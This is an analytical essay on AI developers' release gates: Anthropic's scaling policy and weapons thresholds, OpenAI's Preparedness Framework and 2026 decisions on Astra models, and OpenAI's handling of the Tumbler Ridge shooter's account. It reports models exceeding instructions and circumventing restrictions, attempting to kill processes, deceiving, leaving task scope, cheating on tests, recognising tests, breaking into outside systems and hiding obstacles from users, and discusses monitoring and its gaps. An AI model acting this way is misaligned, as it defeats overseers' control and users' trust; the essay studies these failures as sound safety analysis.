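Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap for its safeguards, which sets what it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. By April 2026 it had announced meeting two of them. One was to launch ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic had chosen two and started work on them. The other was to write an internal report on data retention. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic has started a project or finished a report, but neither achievement measures how much safer the models have become.

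Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He regards flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. The timing supports him, because Anthropic gave up the pledge before the race it feared had made the pledge hard to keep. A company that promises to delay only while it is clearly ahead is committing to delay when doing so would hurt it least.

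Anthropic's reasoning about competition is still plausible, and the new policy is more open in one respect, because Anthropic must acknowledge in its Risk Reports when the absolute risk is high, even if rivals' models are no safer. But the gate is weaker. The old policy set out publicly, in advance, what would happen if the safeguards were not ready, whereas now two executives usually decide and the public learns their reasons afterwards.

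### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known kinds of weapon and people with basic technical training, much like the 2025 threshold. CB-2 covers novel weapons and better-equipped groups. Anthropic revised the definition of CB-2 in May 2026.

In February, a model reached the higher threshold if it could significantly help a group, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, produce weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The revised threshold requires only damage comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace the scarce experts who are the main obstacle, so that a well-funded team could manage without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model that speeds up such a team's work without replacing its key expert might have met the February ability requirement but would not meet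 the later one. Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the threat it is concerned about.

In its system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities. It judged the risk to be no greater than with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, and applied the same ASL-3 protections as for Claude Opus 4.8. The wording still resembles that of May 2025. Anthropic "treats" the model as past the lower threshold, so it can apply the safeguards without proving that they are necessary.

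That caution is harder to apply to the higher threshold because the evidence is less clear-cut. In 2025 Anthropic's tests for its equivalent level included two days of conversations between one specialist and the model, followed by a written judgement. Another test, on creative biology, had no clear pass mark, so Anthropic compared each model with the last. It warned that such comparisons can hide the crossing of a threshold because each step looks small. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was also becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached the threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

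### Google's early alerts and Meta's outcomes

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists dangerous abilities as Critical Capability Levels, and the company leaves a margin for error by setting the alert threshold for its early-warning tests below each level. An alert means that a model may reach the level before the next round of testing, which gives the company time to examine the model more closely and prepare safeguards. Under such a scheme, Anthropic could have recorded Opus 4 as close to the threshold without having to treat it as having crossed it. But the scheme depends on predicting how quickly a model's abilities will grow, and Anthropic's trouble with its sixfold buffer shows how hard that is.

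In its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, Meta first describes a catastrophe it wants to prevent, then the scenarios that could lead to it, and only then assesses how much a model would contribute. If a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out such a scenario, Meta commits to stop developing it. If the model would help significantly without making the scenario possible, Meta does not release it publicly. This way, testers don't have to worry about a high test score that leads to no plausible harm. The approach's weakness is the word "uniquely", which no longer applies once a rival offers the same ability, even though the danger is the same.

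OpenAI also defines its thresholds by ability, in two levels, High and Critical. None of the four companies' thresholds is a limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

### Could the limit be a number?

Nuclear regulators set limits on the expected frequency of serious accidents, and some researchers want AI developers to accept similar limits. In 2025 Anthropic declined to set one for its ASL-3 safeguards because it lacked solid statistics on AI-assisted attacks. It aimed instead to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm.

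A hypothetical calculation shows how serious the difficulty is. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to make such a weapon, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The chance of at least one success is then about 1% a year. If AI multiplies each person's chance by 1.4, this rises to 1.4%, with a range of 0.74% to 2.6% across the whole interval that Hong and colleagues estimated for the multiplier. But the result would be about ten times lower with 100 attempts a year and about ten times higher with 10,000. Whether the model met a 2% limit would therefore depend mainly on a guess about the number of attackers, which testing the model can't improve.

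A limit on the total risk would therefore look more exact than it is. But it would still force developers to state their guesses, which regulators could challenge. When Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" instead, it concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

Numbers work better for the measurable parts of the problem, such as the uplift in a trial, the share of harmless questions a filter blocks or the time taken to close a gap. The cut-off of 2.8 was imperfect, but because Anthropic published it, outsiders could see that Opus 4 scored below it and that Anthropic chose to be more cautious than its own figure required. If a later model scores 3.5 and Anthropic releases it without stronger safeguards, outsiders could see that too, provided Anthropic keeps publishing both the score and the cut-off.

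## Three OpenAI release decisions in 2026

OpenAI describes most of its standards in words rather than setting numerical cut-offs like Anthropic's, and in 2026 it had to use its judgement on three difficult models. It stopped its own staff from using one and later restored limited access. It released another, GPT-6 Astra, but limited the strongest hacking abilities to a few users. It cancelled the release of the third, Astra's successor.

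### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the deployment gate for abilities that could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three of these abilities: help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI research that speeds up AI development.

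Each ability has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes known routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous. In hacking, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the search for useful security flaws and ways to exploit them. A model at the Critical level could open up an unprecedented route to severe harm. In hacking, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

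OpenAI may develop a High model under strong security controls, but it must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. If the model is rated High for hacking, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own unwanted actions before staff use it on a large scale. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards, so it committed to halting development of any Critical model until it had.

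Before a release, staff run automated tests with warning scores that OpenAI chose in advance. If a model seems to have crossed a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which is close to a safety case. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that these work and the remaining risk. OpenAI accepts three main arguments about malicious users: the model refuses them even when they try to trick it, monitoring catches them in time, or only trustworthy people have access. For harm that a model might cause on its own, the arguments can include that it reliably follows instructions, that it shows very little sign of deception, or that people and software would stop it.

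The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reads the reports and recommends what to do. The chief executive or his delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group. He or his delegate also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it.

### An internal model that staff lost and regained

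In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that the model exceeded its instructions and got around technical restrictions to finish its tasks. Earlier models had usually given up at the same obstacles. OpenAI paused access in response.

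OpenAI's tests had not revealed this behaviour, partly because they suited models that work for shorter periods. If a model does something unwanted once in every 2,000 steps on average, a 50-step test has about a 2.5% chance of revealing the fault, while a 5,000-step task has about a 92% chance. Approving each action separately doesn't solve the problem, since a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result nobody would have approved.

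OpenAI made four changes before it restored access. It turned the failures into new tests, and found that better results on them went with safer behaviour in real use. It also trained the model to remember its instructions, because its models had been getting worse at remembering them as tasks grew longer. It added a monitor that followed a task as a whole and could pause it for the user to review. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model had done and when the monitor had intervened.

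Staff then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of these was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. The low severity rating fits the outcome but is arguably too low for what the model tried to do.

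OpenAI did not publish the number of replays and warned that the model might not misbehave the same way twice. If the safeguards missed a serious action one time in ten, 20 replays would still have a 12% chance of showing no serious miss. The replay was therefore reasonable evidence for OpenAI's decision to restore limited access under monitoring, but it would have been weak evidence for a public release. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed.

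Mowshowitz praised the pause and OpenAI's candour, but objected that staff had regained access to a model that still put its goals above its instructions. He doubted that forgetfulness explained the behaviour. He also argued that monitoring works as an extra layer of defence but not as a lasting solution, because more capable models will find more gaps. OpenAI says it also trained the model to take fewer unauthorised actions, but the replay measured what the safeguards caught, and OpenAI published no figure for how often the model still attempted such actions.

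### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It had concluded this only the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests. It also planned to let government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

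Anthropic had taken the same precaution with Claude Opus 4, but its safeguards were ready, whereas OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards and delay parts of Astra's development and release.

*Path to Astra* (2026) describes more evidence that OpenAI collected over the next three and a half weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found more unknown flaws and built working attacks. This trial matters most because the Critical threshold concerns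 unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model. In the same post it announced that the safeguards were good enough for release.

The framework had called for a halt in development until OpenAI specified a Critical standard, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as future work. Meanwhile, some training and testing of Astra continued in environments that met the new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described only a slowdown in development.

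OpenAI could answer that it had not yet confirmed the Critical level, and that it did specify stricter controls on 7 August and paused the work that fell short of them. Even so, it was setting the standard when the model that had to meet it was nearly finished, so outsiders could not compare the September decision with a standard fixed beforehand.

The published results don't settle whether the safeguards were sufficient. In tests where someone tries to trick the model into helping with a cyberattack, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI did not state what refusal rate would have been too low. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker making five attempts would have about a 36% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also relies on filters and on tracking suspicious accounts, so the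 true risk could be much lower.

### One model, several levels of access

According to its launch announcement, OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying users over the following days. The abilities available varied by group.

| User | Access to Astra |
|---|---|
| Most people using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | General use, with limits on cyber requests; the user may have to review an action that the monitor has paused |
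| Developers who connect their own software to Astra | General use with similar limits; a task stops if the monitor flags it |
| Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk | Refusals of a wider range of cyber requests, and closer monitoring |
| A small group of testers | Advanced cybersecurity work from the start |
| Members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work | Advanced cybersecurity work at a later stage |

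OpenAI separates users by how much it trusts them because a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. A hospital's security team and a criminal may both ask Astra to find flaws in the same software. Refusing both might leave the flaws unfixed, while helping both would make it easier for the criminal to attack. Limiting the work to people OpenAI has reason to trust avoids that choice, but only if it can identify them. The framework lists identity checks and measures against banned users who return under new names as possible safeguards.

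OpenAI expected its safeguards to produce false positives that would affect ordinary users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that these could slow or stop long tasks and work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledged that there would be more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and planned to reduce it as it adjusted the safeguards. Without separate levels of access, OpenAI would have had to either withhold Astra from everyone or give everyone its full hacking ability.

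### GPT-6.1 Astra and its alignment tests

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had done poorly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to a report that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks.

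The Preparedness Framework has no capability threshold for alignment. Good behaviour counts instead as one of the safeguards that make a dangerous ability acceptable. The framework lets OpenAI argue, among other things, that a model reliably follows instructions and rarely deceives, and GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on both. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model and had cited the way it stayed within the limits of its tasks as a reason for releasing it. If the successor was as good at hacking but strayed beyond those limits more, OpenAI would have had to rely much more on its monitoring. The framework doesn't specify what level of obedience or deception is acceptable, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell.

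OpenAI released the related GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and moved on to GPT-6.2 in November. The cancellation is the clearest public sign that the company will stop a launch over a model's behaviour, as it promised after withdrawing the flattering ChatGPT update in 2025.

According to the GPT-6.2 system cards, OpenAI tests whether agents get around an explicit refusal, attack systems outside their task, exceed their permissions or hide obstacles from users. It also tests for destructive actions, leaks of sensitive data and unauthorised cooperation with other agents. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 even though it was worse than GPT-6 Astra at admitting obstacles, and has not publicly explained what separates an acceptable decline from a failure.

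### Tests that models recognise as tests

One of OpenAI's strongest results for GPT-6 Astra came from a test of whether models would cheat. Staff gave models very hard hacking exercises and deliberately left them a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards removed, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra may have been less inclined to cheat, or it may have recognised that the opening was a trap.

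More capable models are better at noticing artificial data or an obstacle that looks planted. If a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, the result is a poor guide to what it will do in real use. Surprisingly, models may behave worse when they know they are being tested. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The model's belief about the purpose of the test seems to matter. For example, a model that thinks an exercise is testing its hacking skill may ignore a warning that it would obey in real use.

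The study also found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use. Suppose one model ignores warnings in 20% of tests and 8% of real tasks, and another does so in 10% of tests and 4% of real tasks. The tests rank the two correctly, but a gate that allowed at most 5% in tests would block the second model even though its real rate is acceptable. The same gate could approve a model that does well in tests but ignores warnings too often in real use. OpenAI's tests therefore support the claim that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than other models more strongly than the claim that GPT-6 Astra will almost never cheat.

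To make tests harder for models to recognise, OpenAI has them continue real conversations from which it has removed identifying details. If the task involves tools, another model simulates the tools' responses, and mistakes in the simulation can still reveal that it is a test. OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors, which repeatedly change a situation to find a version in which the model misbehaves. In some cases, they found the model inventing replacement records without telling the user. This method can uncover faults too rare to turn up in ordinary use, but it doesn't show how often they would occur there.

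### Gates before release

A release gate can't prevent harm that a model does during training. OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face in July, and it began to require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. Until then it had not monitored every training run or internal task in which a model used tools. By 18 August it required monitoring of all tests and all reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For Astra, the rule covered every use with tools.

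When monitoring detects worrying activity, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Even if both limits are met, the activity could continue for about an hour, which is a long time for an agent working at machine speed.

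OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Staff also track how often a model triggers warnings during training, and use this to decide whether to continue, change or pause the run.

OpenAI can now check a model during training, before staff use it widely and before release. It supports its decisions at these points with safety cases that draw on tests, internal use and adversarial trials, and it plans to make its auditor agents' work a core part of the evidence. Earlier checks can catch a fault before anyone has promised customers a launch date, but they are less visible to the public.

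### OpenAI as judge of its own gate

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to extracts from his essay in *The Atlantic* that Mowshowitz quotes. He resigned around the beginning of October 2026. Robinson argues that failures are inevitable under what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases systems, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, and that the failures grow with the systems' abilities. He wants AI companies to operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. He wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had not knowingly met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

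OpenAI said in a statement in Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Its record in 2026 supports this. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, acknowledges that the board has also intervened. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in court that the committee had formally asked for models to be delayed twice.

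In response to the essay, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, accepted that a company must learn some things from experience, but objected to releasing a product with known flaws when this teaches it nothing new. OpenAI's long-task model meets this standard, because its faults appeared only in use and OpenAI had limited that use to some of its staff. GPT-6.2 is harder to defend, because OpenAI had already measured its weaker reporting of obstacles. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI agreed with Robinson that AI safety has borrowed too little from safety engineering in other fields.

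None of this shows whether OpenAI stops models as often as it should. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz describes the terms of those agreements.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on publishing what employees tell them |
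| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; the scope of a second study, on monitoring, is not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

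OpenAI argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments confirm safety claims, guard against blind spots and increase transparency. The new agreements should help most with blind spots, because the assessors can see source code, training data and unfinished models. They do less for transparency. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports. It can't do so simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

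The access also falls well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can speak only to certain people. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, says he saw outside assessors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after such a pledge. OpenAI says the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, so Balesni has a dispute with the company, but the terms of the agreements support his point. OpenAI argues that it must balance access against security and confidentiality. That is a fair reason to restrict who can copy a model's weights, but a weaker reason to limit an assessor's study to a single training run.

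In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR had proposed that assessors study a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up its research. OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed study of alignment is narrower than this proposal. After an earlier pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had already called for clearer standards on what assessors and the public should get to see.

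None of the four initial studies checks whether OpenAI follows its own framework, which is the most important gap. An assessor may find that a test is weak without learning whether anyone relied on it to approve a release. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second study of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would receive information on how test results affect release decisions.

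## When to report a user to the police: OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then herself. She killed her mother and brother at home, and five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account over violent content in June 2025, and had considered telling the police but decided against it.

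Developers judge models at release gates, but in this case OpenAI had to predict what one of its users would do.

### What OpenAI knew in June 2025

Two weeks after the attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, how the company had handled the account. OpenAI's software detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to report her. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police because it found no "credible and imminent planning".

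The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, gave a fuller account based on anonymous sources. They said Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting*. About a dozen employees debated the case, and some urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the police.

The victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigations team found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). British Columbia's government alleges in its own suit that OpenAI's leaders rejected that advice. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, leaders overruled the people closest to the evidence, and the problem was as much who made the final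 decision as what the written standard said.

OpenAI had already identified Van Rootselaar as worrying and closed her account, but she opened a second one, which the company discovered only after her name became public. The magazine Mother Jones later reported that ChatGPT had advised her on avoiding detection, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*.

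Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. Officers might have treated a report from OpenAI as one more concern of the same kind, or they might have taken it more seriously than OpenAI did, because they could have combined it with what they already knew about the shooter.

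### Flagging, closing and reporting

OpenAI made three decisions about the account, each with its own threshold. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which OpenAI published in April, explains how the company now makes such decisions.

| Decision | Evidence required | Who decides | Effect on a harmless user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag a conversation | Signs of a possible rule violation or harmful activity | Software | A stranger reads private messages |
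| Close an account | A violation serious enough for a ban, judged in context | Trained reviewers | Loss of the service, with a right of appeal |
| Contact the police | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Staff, after a deeper investigation, with outside expertise in difficult cases | Police learn of private conversations and may come to the door |

Reviewers can close an account by judging what the user has already done, but to decide whether to call the police they must predict what the user will do. A user can therefore clearly deserve a ban without seeming about to hurt anyone.

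The word "imminent" makes that prediction even narrower. OpenAI was right in June 2025 that the threat was not literally imminent, since the attack was about eight months away. Waiting for a threat to become imminent makes sense if the company can still monitor the user when it does, but OpenAI gave up its best chance of seeing how the threat developed when it closed the account.

O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. The company still asks whether a risk is imminent and credible, but staff no longer expect a user to spell out the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria.

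The change addresses a weakness. OpenAI's lawyers have pointed out that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). They meant this as a defence, but it also suggests that staff who waited for her to name the real target would never have seen her do so.

OpenAI had started revising the criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter, which suggests the work began before the attack. A looser standard helps with old cases only if someone reviews them again. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March, Solomon asked OpenAI to revisit every message it had flagged in the past year.

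OpenAI also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds its software uses.

### Why most alerts are false

Software that looks for would-be attackers will mostly flag harmless people because attackers are so rare. Statisticians call this the base rate problem, where the base rate is how common the harmful behaviour is among everything monitored. The problem also affects monitoring of an AI agent's own actions.

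Suppose, for illustration, that 1 billion people use a chatbot each week and 100 of them are planning real violence. The software flags 90 of those 100 and only 0.01% of the harmless users. That would be a remarkably good detector, but it would still produce about 100,000 false alerts along with the 90 true ones. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 16,700 hours a week, which is full-time work for more than 400 people.

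Now add a second check by human reviewers, who keep 90% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Real threats | Harmless users | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | About 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| After the software | 90 | About 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| After the reviewers | 81 | About 1,000 | 1 in 13 |

Each check multiplies the odds that a case is real by its detection rate divided by its false positive rate. For the software that is 0.9 / 0.0001, or 9,000, and for the reviewers it is 0.9 / 0.01, or 90. The reviewers' check leaves about 1,080 cases, few enough to investigate each one carefully. But the reviewers wrongly dismiss 9 real threats, and they never see the 10 that the software missed.

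This multiplication works only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. Suppose the software flags a novelist because her chapter about a shooting reads like a plan. If the reviewer sees only that chapter, he may well make the same mistake. If reviewers kept 30% of the false alerts instead of 1%, 30,000 harmless users would remain along with the 81 real threats, so about 1 in 370 of the remaining users would be a real threat. The second check would then help far less than its accuracy on a random sample of users suggests.

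A second check therefore needs different evidence as well as a different reviewer. OpenAI's reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, which helps, but this evidence still comes from the same person on the same service. Police records of earlier visits to a house would be much more independent, but OpenAI would normally have to contact the police to benefit from them.

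### Choosing a threshold

Someone deciding whether to report a user should compare the costs of the two possible errors. If *p* is the probability that the threat is real, reporting is the better choice when

*p* × (cost of a missed threat) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm).

After the second check in the example, *p* is 81 in 1,081, or 7.5%. Reporting all of these users is then worthwhile if a missed threat is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. Before the second check, a missed threat would have to be about 1,100 times as bad.

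The formula assumes that a report prevents the attack. If police could stop only one attack in five, the ratio of 12 would rise to about 62. Most people would probably still accept 62 unnecessary police visits to prevent a murder, so the rule favours reporting even when an attack is far from certain.

But reporting everyone who passed the second check would send police to about 1,000 harmless people a week, or 52,000 a year. Each false alarm might also do more harm at that volume, because officers who find nothing 12 times out of 13 may stop treating the reports as urgent.

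A deeper investigation can reduce the number of harmless users reported. If it kept 90% of the real threats and 5% of the others, it would leave 73 real threats and 50 harmless users. Each week it would spare 950 people a police visit but miss 8 more threats, so it would be worth doing only if missing a threat did less harm than about 120 wrongful visits. If police could stop only one attack in five, that threshold would rise to nearly 600. Every check discards some real threats, so adding checks is not always the cautious choice.

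The number of reviewers sets another limit. Suppose the company lowers the software's threshold so that it catches 95 of the 100 threats instead of 90, but flags twice as many harmless users. Review now takes about 33,300 hours a week. If the company hires nobody and its staff pick alerts at random, they will review half of them and see only about 48 real threats, down from 90. They could find more by starting with the most alarming cases, but then the extra alerts at the bottom of the list would mostly go unread.

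The resulting rule is to lower a threshold when a missed case does much more harm than a false alarm, but only as far as reviewers can keep up. For flagging, the main limit is usually reviewers' time. Few cases come close to a police report, so at that stage the harm to a wrongly reported person matters more than the time spent on review.

This also matters for Solomon's request. At the invented rates, rechecking every alert from the past year would take nearly 870,000 hours. OpenAI could get most of the benefit in a small fraction of that time by rechecking only the accounts it had closed for violence, starting with those that staff had considered reporting.

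### The case for reporting more users

Victims' families argue that OpenAI had the warning and did not pass it on. Software had flagged Van Rootselaar, reviewers had judged her conversations serious enough for a ban, and some of the staff who discussed the case wanted to call the police. The low base rate of violence is a good reason to distrust an initial software alert, but a much weaker reason to dismiss a case after people have reviewed it and reached those conclusions.

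Canadian ministers made a similar case. Solomon called the decision not to tell the police "very disturbing", The Express Tribune reported, and summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa. After O'Leary's letter, he said he still had not seen a detailed plan for carrying out its promises. Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened legislation if OpenAI did not change quickly, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. In April, Altman apologised to the town in its local newspaper, writing that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the authorities.

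Professional threat assessors have also come across chatbots in other cases. One told Mother Jones (2026) about several in which the chatbot's role was "pretty incredible", and said more people might be vulnerable than he or his colleagues had expected. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from confidential investigations that outsiders can't check. If he is right, though, real threats are more common among chatbot users than a company might assume, and a larger share of its alerts will be true. With 1,000 real threats a week instead of 100, about 45% of the cases left after the second check would be real.

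### The case against

Soon after the attack, OpenAI defended its high bar for reporting users to the police. It said that reporting too readily can cause distress when police arrive at someone's home unannounced, and that it raises privacy concerns, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). OpenAI had an obvious interest in defending its decision, but the concerns are real. People tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else, and an officer at the door may frighten someone who is already unwell.

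Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian group campaigning against the government's proposed law on chatbots, objects on grounds of liberty. He warns in *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, published in The Epoch Times, that companies facing heavy fines will send false positives to the police to protect themselves. He says this could give police access to private conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to read. He also expects people to avoid discussing lawful subjects, including their own mental health.

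If he is right about that last point, a lower threshold could lose some of its benefit. If a third of the people planning violence stopped confiding in the chatbot, the software in the example would catch 60 instead of 90. Many more people who were never dangerous would lose a place to talk, and the chatbot could no longer point them to help. Neilson doesn't measure how many users would stop confiding in it, so the size of the effect is a guess.

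These objections apply more strongly to flagging more conversations, which would expose many more harmless users to review, than to reporting a few more of the cases that trained staff have already found alarming. OpenAI's early 2026 revision targeted those cases, so it is easier to defend than a general lowering of its thresholds.

Companies can also respond in milder ways than calling the police. OpenAI directs users in distress to local crisis services, and it may notify a teenager's parents, if their accounts are linked, when reviewers see signs of acute distress. In April it was planning to let adults choose a trusted contact for similar alerts. A mistaken referral or alert harms the user less than a mistaken police report, so the threshold can be lower.

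### The courts and Bill C-34

By late November, OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs include the families, survivors, the British Columbia government and the local school district. The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian.

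On 18 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits. One plaintiff had invoked California psychotherapists' duty to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, Infobae reports. It also argues that the constitutional right to free speech protects conversations with chatbots, and that product liability does not apply to ChatGPT because it is a service. OpenAI has made a similar argument about the duty to warn in Florida, where victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University are suing it.

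The comparison with psychotherapists is imperfect because therapists and OpenAI's reviewers each have advantages the other lacks. A therapist knows the patient and can ask questions, while the reviewers have only the messages. But a therapist rarely has a dozen colleagues to consult or a written record of everything the patient said.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the police investigation, but Corley replied that neither the province nor the RCMP had asked for secrecy, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The court set the release for 8 December and a hearing on OpenAI's request to move the case to British Columbia for 17 December.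 Once public, the logs will help outsiders judge whether the June 2025 messages met OpenAI's own standard. As of early December, the court had not decided whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone.

Canada's government responded in June with *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation as soon as a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, then direct the user to a crisis service with a human available. The same rule would cover suicide and self-harm. Software can do this without waiting for a reviewer, so staffing does not limit how often it happens, and a false positive leads to an interruption instead of a police visit.

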